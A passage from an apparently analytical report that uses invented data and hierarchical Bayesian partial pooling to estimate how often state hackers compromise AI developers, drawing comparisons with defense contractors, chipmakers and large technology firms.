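The method's long history is some reassurance that it is practical, but insurers usually have many customers from which to estimate K. OpenActTexts notes that actuaries sometimes choose K by judgment, and that a larger K makes the estimate more stable but less responsive to new claims. An analyst with four groups of firms has to rely on judgment much more than an insurer does.

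### One developer with four clean years

The formula also works for a single company. Suppose an AI developer has gone four years without a known compromise. Its own rate is zero, but its four firm-years get a weight of only 4/22, or 18%. The posterior mean is 1.98/22, or 0.09 compromises per year, and the annual probability of a compromise is 8.4%. If a state group then compromised the developer in its fifth year, the probability would rise to 11.9%. Without pooling, it would rise from zero to 18%.

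Oddly, the 8.4% estimate for this developer is higher than the 7.4% for AI developers as a group, even though the developer has no recorded intrusions and the group does. This happens because the calculation treats the developer as a separate group and moves its estimate toward the average for all four groups. It leaves out the other AI developers' record, which suggests a lower rate.

The calculation also uses b, which describes differences between groups, to describe differences between individual firms. Two AI developers could differ by more or less than the average defense contractor and the average chipmaker do. Fixing both problems requires a model that includes firms and sectors separately.

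### Firms within sectors

In the fuller model, each firm's number of compromises follows a Poisson distribution with its own rate, and the logarithm of that rate is a sum:

log rate = common mean + sector effect + firm effect + covariates

The common mean describes a typical firm in a typical sector. The sector effect is how far a sector's typical rate lies above or below that mean, and the firm effect is how far a firm's rate lies above or below what is typical for its sector. Sector effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the between-sector spread, and firm effects come from another with standard deviation σ. Covariates are measured characteristics, such as number of employees, that may explain some of the differences between firms. Modeling the logarithm of the rate keeps every rate positive and makes the effects multiply, so a sector effect of 0.7 roughly doubles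 the rate of every firm in the sector.

Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, describe nearly the same structure for cyber insurance claims. Their model has shared effects for a company's sector and country, and can include an individual effect that the insurer updates as claims arrive. They simulate a set of customers with company size and security maturity as covariates. In that simulation, they set the standard deviation to 0.32 for sector effects and 0.17 for country effects, so a sector one standard deviation above average has about 1.4 times the usual odds of an attack. These values are for insured attacks, which mostly come from criminals, so they may not apply to attacks by state groups.

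In this model, the developer with four clean years borrows from the other AI developers as well as from other sectors. If σ is 0.5, a rough calculation gives it an annual probability of about 7%, slightly below the AI developers' 7.4% because its record is clean.

The model can make three kinds of prediction:

- For a firm with a record, it uses the estimated sector effect and the firm's own estimated effect.
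- For a new firm in a sector with data, it uses the estimated sector effect, but the firm effect could be anything the normal distribution allows.
- For a firm in a sector without data, both effects are unknown, and the prediction has to allow for the full spread of sectors and of firms.

The table below shows how much the uncertainty grows. It uses τ = 0.64, which gives the log-normal distribution the same relative spread as the gamma prior. This value comes from a formula in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh, 1986). The firm-to-firm spread σ is again 0.5, an invented value. The ranges are approximate and are calculated as if the common mean were known. They all have a middle estimate of 0.10 so that readers can compare their widths.

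| Firm (invented data) | Standard deviation of log rate | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contractor with 2 compromises in 20 years | 0.43 | 0.043 to 0.23 |
| New defense contractor | 0.54 | 0.035 to 0.29 |
| New AI developer | 0.71 | 0.025 to 0.40 |
| Firm in a sector without data | 0.81 | 0.020 to 0.49 |

The estimate for the new AI developer is closer to the one for the firm in an unknown sector than to the one for the new defense contractor, because 20 firm-years with one compromise are little evidence about the AI sector as a whole. Even 20 years of the defense contractor's own data narrow its range only moderately, and four years without a compromise would barely narrow it.

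*Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Noisy Gamma Processes* (2024) reports a larger benefit for equipment that wears out gradually. It predicts when an observed unit will fail much more precisely than when a new unit will, because the prediction for a new unit has to average over the differences between units. Engineers can measure wear many times before a failure, but a firm that has not been hacked provides only a count of zero.

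The wide ranges also raise the mean rate above the middle estimate, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. For the firm in an unknown sector, the mean is 0.14 and the middle estimate is 0.10. An insurer that used the middle estimate to set premiums would charge too little on average.

Like the plain Poisson model, this one leaves out good and bad years. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, studied 504,624 disk drives of 99 models, which roughly correspond to sectors here. They tested forecasts of annual failures for well-observed drive models. When the forecasts ignored variation from year to year, their 95% ranges contained only 44% of the actual counts. When the forecasts allowed for bad years, both for the whole fleet and for single drive models, the ranges contained 92%.

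Ignoring bad years probably does less harm to a forecast for a single AI developer than to one for an insurer covering many developers, because chance alone makes a single developer's small counts vary a lot.

### Why shrinkage reduces total error

A group's observed rate is its true rate plus luck. Luck spreads the observed rates further apart than the true ones, so the highest observed rates are usually too high and the lowest too low. Moving them all toward the average corrects for this.

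Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the idea on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits divided by official at-bats) after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, but the later ones only from .200 to .346. To make their predictions, they converted the early averages to a scale on which luck affects every player about equally, then moved each converted average 79% of the way to the common mean.

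On that scale, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5. The shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The test did not especially favor shrinkage, because Efron and Morris had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter.

The improvement also occurs outside baseball. Charles Stein and Willard James had proved that, for normal estimates of equal precision, a suitable amount of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The result requires at least four groups when the analyst estimates the common mean from the same data.

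The four groups in the invented data just meet that requirement, but the guaranteed benefit is small. Efron and Morris's limit guarantees an 83% reduction in expected error with 18 groups, but only 25% with four, if all the groups have the same true value. If the groups differ, the guaranteed reduction is smaller. The firms' records also differ in length, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. With so few groups, most of the benefit has to come from judging well how much the groups differ.

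Records of nuclear pump failures are closer to the hacking problem, because they are Poisson counts over unequal periods. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh analyzed ten pumps at the Farley 1 plant, which ran for between about 1,000 and 126,000 hours. Their data are now a standard example for statistical software. The usual version, which MultiBUGS's *Pumps* attributes to a 1993 paper by George and colleagues, gives a and b prior distributions of their own, called hyperpriors, so that the data help to determine how much to shrink. For that version, Mamba's *Pumps* reports average fitted values of about 0.70 for a and 0.93 for b. Since b is measured in thousands of hours, the prior has as much weight as about 930 hours of operation.

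| Pump | Failures | Thousands of hours | Own rate | Approximate weight on own rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 94% | 0.101 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 53% | 0.87 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.90 | 69% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 22 | 10.5 | 2.10 | 92% | 1.98 |

Pumps 9 and 10 have similar failure rates, but the estimate for pump 9 moves almost three times as far because its record is shorter. Pump 7, with one event and a weight of 53% on its own record, resembles the invented AI developers. Even a small weight on the average can matter a lot for a group with a very low rate. Pump 2's own record gets 94% of the weight, but its estimated rate still rises by more than half because its own rate is less than a tenth of the average.

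Unlike the baseball data, the pump data do not include later failures, so they show how shrinkage works but not whether it improves the estimates. They also show how a covariate can help. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found that the four pumps with the longest records ran continuously, while the other six ran intermittently or on standby. The continuous pumps failed 0.14 times per thousand hours and the others 0.90 times. When Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh analyzed the two kinds separately, each pump's estimate moved toward the average for its own kind. If AI developers differ from other firms in some measurable way that affects how often they are hacked, including that difference as a covariate could similarly move their estimates toward the average for firms like them.

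### When the group is unusual

Shrinkage can lower the total error while raising the error for some groups. Clemente's early average was .400, and shrinkage reduced his estimate to .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was slightly further off than his early average. In a simulation with 15 known rates, Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found that ordinary shrinkage lowered the mean squared error for the middle rate from 0.030 to 0.020 but raised it for the smallest from 0.007 to 0.019. Efron and Morris warn that the expected squared error for a single group can rise to as much as k/4 times its original value, where k is the number of groups.

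This objection is serious here because the aim is to estimate the rate for AI developers, and a better estimate for chipmakers would not make up for a worse one for them. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) attribute the problem to the usual method, which moves every player's estimate the same fraction of the way to the mean, however unusual the player is. Their preferred priors give extreme values more probability, so they move unusual players' estimates less. One of these priors raises Clemente's estimate to .314.

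But a group can have an unusual record by chance. Thurman Munson had the second-lowest early average, .178, and then hit .316, the second-highest average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage improved his estimate by raising it to .244. Jay Johnstone fell from .333 to .222. The early averages alone could not have shown that Clemente was exceptional, while Munson had mostly been unlucky and Johnstone mostly lucky. Efron and Morris knew Clemente was exceptional from his performance in earlier years.

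With b = 18 and a prior mean of 0.11, the shrunken estimate for the invented AI developers has a lower expected squared error than the group's own observed rate whenever the true rate is between about 0.035 and 0.35 per firm-year. Shrinkage would reduce that error by 72% if the true rate were 0.11, but make it almost five times as large if the true rate were 0.01. Shrinkage therefore improves the estimate if AI developers differ moderately from other firms, but worsens it if they are hacked about a tenth as often.

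Shrinkage could also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Ascolani and colleagues point out that when groups' outcomes are negatively associated, moving their estimates toward each other is undesirable. Hacking rates could be negatively associated if a state has a limited number of skilled intruders and moves them from defense contractors to AI developers, since the rate at AI developers would rise as the rate at contractors fell. An analyst with evidence of such a shift should not use a falling rate at defense contractors to lower the estimate for AI developers.

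## How much do sectors differ, and can three of them tell us?

The between-sector spread τ determines how far partial pooling moves the AI developers' estimate toward the average for all groups. The estimate of 7.4% for the invented AI developers was based on a fairly large spread. The other three groups' rates suggest a smaller spread, which raises the estimate to 9.4%, but three rates are too few to establish how large the spread is.

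### An estimate from three rates

Chance makes the observed rates vary more across sectors than the true rates do. The method of moments corrects for this by estimating the total variance and subtracting the part expected from chance.

The invented rates for defense contractors, chipmakers and technology firms are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.15 per firm-year, with an average of 0.11. They differ from that average by 0.01, −0.05 and 0.04. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0042, and dividing by two (one less than the number of sectors) gives a variance of 0.0021.

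The variance due to luck in each group's rate is the rate divided by the group's firm-years. This is 0.0006 for defense contractors, 0.0006 for chipmakers and 0.0015 for technology firms, or 0.0009 on average. The total variance among the three sectors' rates is 0.0021, so subtracting this average leaves 0.0012 for true differences between sectors. The calculation excludes AI developers because luck alone gives their rate a variance of 0.0025, more than the total variance among the other three.

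A variance of 0.0012 corresponds to a τ of about 0.31 on the log scale, so about 95% of sectors would have rates within a factor of 1.8 of the typical rate. The weight of the prior, b, is the average rate divided by this variance, or 92 firm-years, up from the 18 assumed earlier. The AI developers' own record gets a weight of 18%, down from 53%. Their estimated rate rises to 0.099 and their annual probability of compromise to 9.4%.

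### How little three sectors determine

The estimate of 92 firm-years is fragile. If chipmakers had suffered four compromises instead of six, the prior would be worth 43 firm-years and the estimate for AI developers would be 8.2%. With eight compromises, the prior would be worth about 440 firm-years and the estimate would be 10.7%, partly because the average rate would also rise. With nine, the subtraction would give a negative variance, which analysts treat as zero. A count of six typically varies by two or three through chance, so all of these results are compatible with the same true rate for chipmakers.

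The sectors may not differ at all. If all three had the same true rate, their observed rates would still be at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed records most probable, is zero spread between sectors. It differs from the method of moments estimate because maximum likelihood gives more weight to the defense contractors' long record, and their rate is close to the average.

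The following table compares four possible spreads, with the average rate held at 0.11. The third column shows how probable the three sectors' records are under each spread, relative to no spread.

| Spread τ (invented data) | Prior's weight in firm-years | Relative probability of the records | AI developers' annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 10.4% |
| 0.31 | 92 | 0.78 | 9.4% |
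| 0.64 | 18 | 0.25 | 7.4% |
| 1.02 | 5 | 0.04 | 5.9% |

The records are only about three times as probable under a prior worth 92 firm-years as under one worth 18. An analyst with good reasons from outside these records to expect large differences between sectors could reasonably keep the original 18. Only the largest spread in the table fits the records badly.

Longer records for the same three sectors would do little to improve an estimate of how much sectors differ, and adding sectors would help much more. Even if analysts knew the three sectors' true rates exactly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of all sectors' rates would run from about half the observed value to more than six times it, assuming the rates are normally distributed. With 20 sectors, the interval would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times the observed value.

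### Why one value is not enough

With b = 92, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15% for the AI developers' annual probability. This interval accounts for luck in the AI developers' record, but not for uncertainty about how much sectors differ.

A fully Bayesian analysis puts a hyperprior on τ and averages the results over its plausible values. If every value of τ is equally likely beforehand, the AI developers' estimated probability is about 9.3% and the interval is about 3% to 15%. The estimate hardly changes, but the lower end of the interval falls by almost half, because if the groups differ widely, AI developers could be much safer than the others.

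That calculation still holds the average rate at 0.11, although the average is also estimated from only three sectors. The effect of this second uncertainty is easiest to see for a sector with no data of its own. On the log scale, the three observed rates have a mean equivalent to 0.103 per firm-year and a standard deviation of 0.48. If both numbers were exactly right, 95% of sectors would have rates between 0.040 and 0.26. Because both are estimated from three values, an analyst should use Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which widens the range to between 0.010 and 1.1. In annual probabilities, the range grows from 4–23% to 1–67%.

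This example exaggerates slightly because it treats the observed rates as the true ones. AI developers also have 20 firm-years of data, which make the highest rates very unlikely. But the example still shows that we can learn little about a fourth sector from three others.

### Choosing a hyperprior for few groups

Andrew Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) gives the standard advice on this problem. Many analysts had used an inverse-gamma prior for the variance between groups, with settings so small that the prior was supposed to have no influence. Gelman showed that when the true variance may be close to zero, the results can depend heavily on exactly how small those settings are. The invented data are such a case, because the maximum likelihood estimate of the spread is zero.

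Gelman recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation instead, unless there are few groups. A uniform prior does not produce a valid posterior with one or two groups. It does with three, but that posterior can give substantial probability to implausibly large spreads. Gelman demonstrated this with results from coaching programs at eight schools. The uniform prior worked well with all eight, but with only the first three it allowed differences between schools far larger than anyone would expect from coaching.

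For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggested a half-t prior, the positive half of a Student's t distribution. One version is the half-Cauchy, which favors moderate values and declines slowly beyond them. The analyst uses knowledge of the subject to judge the largest plausible spread, then sets the prior's scale somewhat above it. In the school example, this prior removed the extreme values, and the data determined the estimate within the plausible range.

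The advice makes the analyst's judgment explicit, but with three sectors the analyst still has to decide how much sectors could plausibly differ. The best evidence for that comes from studies that cover more sectors.

### The actuarial society's simulation

In the cyber insurance model by Lopez and colleagues, which the Casualty Actuarial Society published, the log odds that a company suffers at least one attack in a year have a variance of 0.10145 across sectors and 0.0284 across countries. The standard deviation for sectors is therefore 0.32, so 95% of sectors have odds between 0.54 and 1.87 times the average. For countries, the range is 0.72 to 1.39.

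At annual probabilities near 10%, differences in log odds are nearly the same as differences in log rates. If the invented sectors had this spread, the prior would be worth about 85 firm-years, and the AI developers' annual probability would be 9.3%. The method of moments gave almost the same result, but only by coincidence.

The two variances are simulation settings, not estimates from claims, and Lopez and colleagues give no derivation for them where they set up the simulation. Their benchmark was the 2022 Hiscox Cyber Readiness Report, a survey of companies in eight countries. They call it one of the most reliable sources available, but warn that nobody outside Hiscox can tell how it chose its sample.

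The paper's appendix also lists coefficients for each sector within each country. In the United States, finance has the highest odds of attack, 2.5 times those of services, which has the lowest. Information and manufacturing, the sectors that would contain most large technology firms and chipmakers, differ by only 9%. In the United Kingdom, those two differ by 34%, and finance is below the national average. The differences between sectors vary by country, which is a reason not to rely too much on any single figure for the spread.

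### Cyentia's study of 20 sectors

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the cybersecurity research firm Cyentia Institute, analyzes a commercial database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, with data from 2008 to 2024. It counts each organization's incidents in overlapping 12-month periods. According to *Cyentia's Cyber Risk Data & Methodology*, the firm fits negative binomial distributions to such counts, with random effects for industry and revenue, which is a form of partial pooling.

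The study reports each sector's probability of at least one incident as a multiple of the median across all organizations. Utilities have the lowest multiple, 0.62, and education the highest, 1.60. The logarithms of the 20 multiples have a standard deviation of about 0.26. The true spread may be a little larger, because a random-effects model moved the estimates toward each other.

Company size makes a bigger difference than sector. Companies with revenue below $10 million have a multiple of 0.60, and those above $100 billion have 3.46, so the largest are almost six times as likely to have an incident as the smallest. Across sectors, the highest multiple is only 2.6 times the lowest. Someone comparing giant technology firms with medium-sized defense contractors could therefore mistake an effect of size for an effect of sector. Including revenue or the number of employees as a covariate would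 reduce that risk.

The table below applies the published spreads to the invented data, again with an average rate of 0.11.

| Source of the spread | τ | Prior's weight in firm-years | AI developers' annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the earlier calculation | 0.64 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Method of moments, three invented sectors | 0.31 | 92 | 9.4% |
| Lopez and colleagues | 0.32 | 85 | 9.3% |
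| Cyentia, 20 sectors | 0.26 | 131 | 9.7% |

The published values are close together, which suggests that ordinary cyber incidents differ only moderately between broad sectors. But two problems with Cyentia's figures limit how an analyst can use them.

One problem is that Cyentia's denominator includes only organizations already in the incident database, because the firm did not know how many exist worldwide. Cyentia acknowledges that this leaves out some very secure or lucky organizations and describes its estimates as upper bounds. The probabilities are therefore too high for a typical firm, and the comparison between sectors may also be wrong. Suppose two sectors have 1,000 firms each, and 50 firms in each sector suffer an incident this year. If the database contains 100 firms from one sector and 500 from the other, the method would give probabilities of 50% and 10%, although the true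 figure is 5% for both.

A separate comparison in the study gives some indication of how much this matters. Cyentia sets each revenue tier's incidents against the number of firms in that tier. The multiple is 620 for companies with more than $100 billion in revenue and 0.53 for those with less than $10 million, a gap of more than a thousand times instead of six. The results differ partly because this comparison counts all incidents, while the other estimates the chance of at least one, but the choice of denominator probably accounts for most of the difference.

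The other problem is that two of the study's charts rank manufacturing and information in opposite orders. In the chart of current probabilities, a typical manufacturer has an 11.2% chance of an incident in the next 12 months, compared with 8.4% for an information company. In the appendix chart, manufacturing has a multiple of 1.03 and information has 1.55.

A difference in time periods could explain this. The first chart gives the latest estimate, and manufacturing's probability has risen from about 2% over 15 years. The appendix chart gives no period, but it may average over many years, including those when manufacturers had few incidents. This is a guess, so an analyst should ask Cyentia before using either chart to compare chipmakers with technology firms. If it is right, sectors can change rank within the period a model covers, and a constant effect for each sector would describe them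 poorly.

### Models that measure other kinds of variation

Several other published models use the negative binomial distribution or random effects, but most of them estimate something other than the spread between sectors.

*Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, a paper by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, covers 41 organizations that hired the same company to monitor their networks. An intrusion was counted when an analyst confirmed active malware on an organization's computers. Research-oriented organizations had about 6.5 times as many intrusions as ordinary ones, and educational institutions had about 14 times as many, after adjusting for web traffic, policy violations and other factors.

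These differences are much larger than Cyentia's, but they come from only seven research organizations and two educational ones. The paper's standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 2.5 to 17 times for research and 1.5 to 130 times for education. The researchers classified an organization as research-oriented if Google Scholar listed more than 1,000 records for it. An AI developer that publishes a lot might meet that threshold, but this would not make it similar to the seven in the Army laboratory's sample.

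The model also has a heterogeneity parameter, which describes how much organizations' rates vary beyond what the predictors explain. The researchers did not estimate it but tried values from 0.01 to 1.5, and different measures of fit were best at opposite ends of that range. Two measures were best at values of 1.3 or more, but the researchers preferred 0.01 because it fitted two organizations with many intrusions much better. At an average rate of 0.11, a value of 0.01 would give the prior as much weight as about 900 firm-years of data, while 1.31 would give it the weight of about 7. Even 41 organizations were too few to choose between those values, though this parameter describes differences between individual organizations, not sectors.

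Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found in *Hype and heavy tails* that the daily number of publicly reported US data breaches varied far too much for a Poisson distribution but fitted a negative binomial almost perfectly. They suggest that differences in rates among organizations and attackers could produce this pattern. They also note that companies may announce breaches on Fridays or before holidays to attract less attention, which would produce the same pattern even if all organizations had the same rate. Their models separate malicious breaches from negligent ones, such as lost laptops, but do not estimate how much rates differ between sectors.

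*Comprehensive Statistical Modeling of Cyber Risks and Analysis of Data Breaches* (Sun, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, uses the same source of breach records. Its main model covers 69 quarters and separates businesses from schools, government bodies and nonprofits. The non-business group had an estimated 20% fewer breaches per quarter than businesses, but the 95% interval runs from 63% fewer to 46% more.

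The random effects in this model capture variation between quarters, not between sectors. The gap between the two groups has a random-effect variance of 0.0199, so it typically rises or falls by about 15% between quarters. This helps show how stable sector differences are over time, but not how large they are. Sun also points out that the data contain no measure of exposure. The non-business group could have fewer breaches because it contains fewer organizations.

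*Pricing Cyber Insurance*, by Ballestra, D'Amato and colleagues, compares far more than three groups and uses the number of firms in each as the denominator. It combines 15 years of data breaches with census counts of firms in 48 US states and the District of Columbia. A model with one national rate fitted much worse than models that let the rate vary by state. One of the paper's models partially pools the states, which matters most for those with little data, such as North Dakota, with only four breaches in that time.

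With 49 groups, the data can determine the spread reasonably well, so the choice of hyperprior matters less. Ballestra and colleagues found that models in which each state's estimate draws mainly on data from neighboring states fitted even better on two of their three criteria. But the spread between states can't be used to estimate the spread between sectors, because each state contains firms of every kind.

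No published model appears to estimate compromise rates for defense contractors, chipmakers, large technology firms and AI developers together. An analyst has to build one from separate records and use studies of other groups to estimate how much the rates are likely to vary between sectors.

### Ordinary incidents and state intrusions

The published spreads between sectors come mostly from data on crime and accidents. In the simulation by Lopez and colleagues, about 31% of attacks are business email fraud and 30% are denial-of-service attacks, which overload a company's servers without breaking into them. Cyentia's incidents include ransomware, accidental disclosures and system failures. Its public records rarely identify the attacker, so an analyst cannot calculate a separate spread for state intrusions.

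Criminals who want money can attack almost any company with weak defenses. Intelligence services want particular secrets, so their targets are probably more concentrated in a few sectors. Cyentia has some evidence of this from a threat-intelligence service that tracks news of attacks. In 2024, the three groups behind the most incidents in the public sector were GhostEmperor, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, all of which researchers or governments have linked to the Chinese state. In healthcare, the top three were criminal ransomware groups. Yet both sectors have the same overall multiple in Cyentia's appendix, 1.34. Sectors with equal rates of ordinary incidents can evidently have very different rates of state intrusion.

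The spread could also be smaller here than across Cyentia's 20 sectors, which include construction, agriculture and restaurants. Those three hold few secrets that a foreign government would want. The four groups in the invented data all hold valuable technology, so their rates of state intrusion may be closer together. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so a hyperprior should leave room for both.

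A half-normal prior on τ with a scale of 0.5 is one reasonable choice. The half-normal is the positive half of a normal distribution. At this scale, half of its probability lies below 0.34, near the published values, and 5% lies above 0.98, where a sector one standard deviation above average would have at least 2.7 times the typical rate. A half-Cauchy prior with the same scale declines more slowly, with 5% of its probability above 6.4. At that value, such a sector would have about 600 times the typical rate, which is hard to believe for any of these groups.

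The invented AI developers' annual probability of compromise is about 9.6% with the half-normal hyperprior and an average rate of 0.11, compared with 9.3% under the uniform hyperprior. The choice of hyperprior therefore matters much less here than whether chipmakers had four compromises or eight.

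## Are AI developers exchangeable with defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms?

The pooled estimates so far treat the AI developers' compromise rate as one more draw from the distribution that produced the other sectors' rates. That is reasonable if an analyst has no reason, before seeing the counts, to expect AI developers to be compromised more or less often than the others. As of late 2026, there is some reason to expect more compromises, because security reviews have rated the defenses of OpenAI and Anthropic as too weak to stop skilled state hackers. But nobody appears to have published ratings of the other three groups on the same scale, so it is hard to tell how large an adjustment the ratings justify.

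### What exchangeability means

The four sectors' rates are exchangeable for an analyst if swapping the sectors' names would leave the analyst's beliefs unchanged. If the analyst gives some probability to defense contractors having a rate of 0.05 and AI developers 0.20, the reverse must be equally probable. In symbols, the joint probability density p satisfies

p(λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, λ₄) = p(λ₃, λ₁, λ₄, λ₂)

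for any four values, and the same holds for each of the 24 possible orders.

Partial pooling requires only that the sectors' rates be exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than the equal rates that complete pooling needs. An analyst could be certain that one of two sectors has a rate of 0.05 and the other 0.20, and still regard them as exchangeable if each is equally likely to have the lower rate.

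One way to test a judgment of exchangeability is to ask how likely each of the four groups is to have the highest rate. Someone who considers the groups exchangeable has to give each a 25% chance. If the other three groups are exchangeable and rates follow a log-normal distribution, someone who gives AI developers a 50% chance believes their typical rate is about 1.3 times the others' when the between-sector spread τ is 0.31, and about 1.7 times when τ is 0.64.

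The judgment matters because of a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. Under the theorem, if an endless series of yes-or-no events is exchangeable, the events behave as if each were an independent draw with the same unknown probability. Later mathematicians extended the result to quantities such as rates. An analyst who regards an endless series of sectors as exchangeable should therefore treat their rates as independent draws from a common but unknown distribution. The hierarchical model has this structure, and its hyperprior describes the analyst's uncertainty about the common distribution. The theorem does not determine whether that distribution is gamma, log-normal or something else.

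De Finetti's theorem can fail with only four sectors. Suppose a state has a single hacking team, which picks one of the four sectors at random and attacks only that one. The sectors' intrusion rates are exchangeable, since each sector is equally likely to be the target. But they are also negatively associated, because a high rate in one sector means lower rates in the others, and independent draws from a common distribution cannot have this property. Partial pooling would then mislead the analyst, even though the analyst was right to judge the rates exchangeable.

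### Exchangeability within groups

A model with both firms and sectors relies on a weaker condition, partial exchangeability. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, define it for grouped data. Shuffling members within a group leaves the joint probability unchanged, but moving a member to another group may change it. In their example, students' exam results may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. They note that a hierarchical model preserves this structure and that versions of de Finetti's theorem exist for partial exchangeability.

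An analyst has to judge separately whether the firms are exchangeable, because they may not be even if the sectors are. The 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks include Microsoft and some far smaller companies, and few people would expect them all to have the same compromise rate. The Senate committee's contractors included airlines and computer-services suppliers, which had very different intrusion records.

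An analyst could instead assume only that AI developers are exchangeable with one another, and assume nothing about firms in other sectors. Fong and Holmes study a method that does this. To check whether a value is plausible for a group's next member, the method adds that value to the group's data and ranks how well it fits compared with the existing members. The resulting intervals have guaranteed coverage even if the Bayesian model is wrong.

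But the guarantee is useless for a small group. With 12 developers, even the worst-fitting value ranks last of 13, which gives it a score of 1/13, or 7.7%. A 95% interval excludes only values with scores of 5% or less, so it would exclude nothing. The group would need at least 19 members to exclude any value. For AI developers, a useful estimate has to rely on an assumption about other firms or on the analyst's prior.

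### Exchangeability after an adjustment

Firms that differ in known ways may still be exchangeable once a model accounts for those differences. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith developed this idea for regression models in 1972. Once the hierarchical model includes a covariate, only the part of each sector's effect that the covariate doesn't explain has to be exchangeable. With the nuclear pumps, for example, exchangeability was more plausible among pumps of the same kind than across all ten.

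In 1981, Lindley and Melvin Novick used an invented medical trial to show that not every measured difference belongs in the model. Overall, 50% of treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of untreated ones. But the treatment seemed to harm both sexes: 60% of treated men recovered, compared with 70% of untreated men, and 20% of treated women recovered, compared with 30% of untreated women. The treated group did better overall because most of its patients were men, who recovered more often with or without treatment. A doctor should therefore compare patients of the same sex and avoid the treatment.

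Lindley and Novick then used the same numbers for an agricultural trial, replacing treatment and no treatment with two plant varieties, and sex with height. In this case a farmer should use the overall figures, because the variety partly determines how tall a plant grows. The numbers alone cannot show which comparison is right, because that depends on what causes what.

A company that discovers an intruder will often spend more on security afterwards, so high spending can be a result of compromises as well as a protection against them. If an analyst adjusts for spending at the end of the study period, good security may look useless or even harmful. Spending measured before the period begins is safer to use, although an earlier intrusion could still have influenced it.

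### How the three groups compare with AI developers

The table compares each group with independent AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The entries are broad judgments because no study appears to have measured all seven features across the four groups.

| Feature | Defense contractors | Chipmakers | Large technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a state | Similar, for firms with important military secrets | Similar, with secrets concentrated in a few firms | Mixed, since customers' data is also a target |
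| Likely state intruders | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Security spending and maturity | Stricter rules, and separate networks for classified work | Long experience of guarding designs, but factories that are hard to update | Larger and older security teams |
| Size and staff | From tiny suppliers to much larger firms | Often larger | Much larger |
| Cloud and supplier exposure | Many subcontractors | Equipment makers and, for some firms, outside factories | Often own the cloud that AI developers rent |
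| Age | Mostly older | Mostly older | Mostly older |
| Speed of growth | Usually slower | Slower, with exceptions such as Nvidia | Usually slower |

**Defense contractors** are the closest match to AI developers in the interest they attract from states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, describes a small number of private AI companies facing state threats too great for any one company to handle alone. A policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance among its priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but this seems unlikely to explain the concern about states.

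Defense contractors differ from AI developers mainly in how they work with the government. The FBI and Defense Department warn contractors about intrusions, though not reliably, and contractors' staff need a security clearance to handle classified information. Gekker and colleagues list classified threat intelligence and better personnel vetting among the measures that AI companies still need. Contractors also keep classified information on separate networks, while AI developers have to connect their most valuable models to the internet to sell access to them.

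These differences suggest a higher rate for AI developers than for a contractor of equal interest to foreign states. But the best contractor data comes from airlines, shipping companies and computer-services suppliers. An AI developer may well have better security than a shipping company had in 2013, so it is unclear whether to adjust the rate from that data up or down.

**Chipmakers** resemble AI developers in that only a few companies hold the most advanced knowledge, so a state that wants it has few places to look. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* considers the ideas and methods behind AI models, which can be spread over code, documents, experiments and people's memories. A spy could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Chipmaking knowledge is probably similar in this respect.

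Model weights are files that a thief can copy and use, whereas someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory that can make the chip. An earlier RAND study of how to protect weights (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Weights may therefore be worth more to a thief than most chip secrets, which would mean more attempts to steal them.

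Intruders can also get into some chipmakers' networks through their factories, which AI developers don't have. Factories contain many specialized machines, some of which run old software and cannot easily be stopped for an update. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them, so its network may have more in common with an AI developer's than with a factory owner's. An analyst could record whether each chipmaker runs factories and use that as a covariate.

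**Large technology firms** are the most similar to AI developers in staff and systems. They hire engineers with the same skills, and some train frontier models themselves. The clearest difference is their size. A company with more employees has more people for hackers to deceive and more forgotten accounts. Russian hackers entered Microsoft's email through an old test account, and a company founded in 2021 has had less time to accumulate such accounts. In the Cyentia Institute's study, the largest companies were almost six times as likely to have an incident as the smallest. Adjusting for size would therefore lower the estimate for AI developers, though Cyentia's incidents are mostly crime and accidents.

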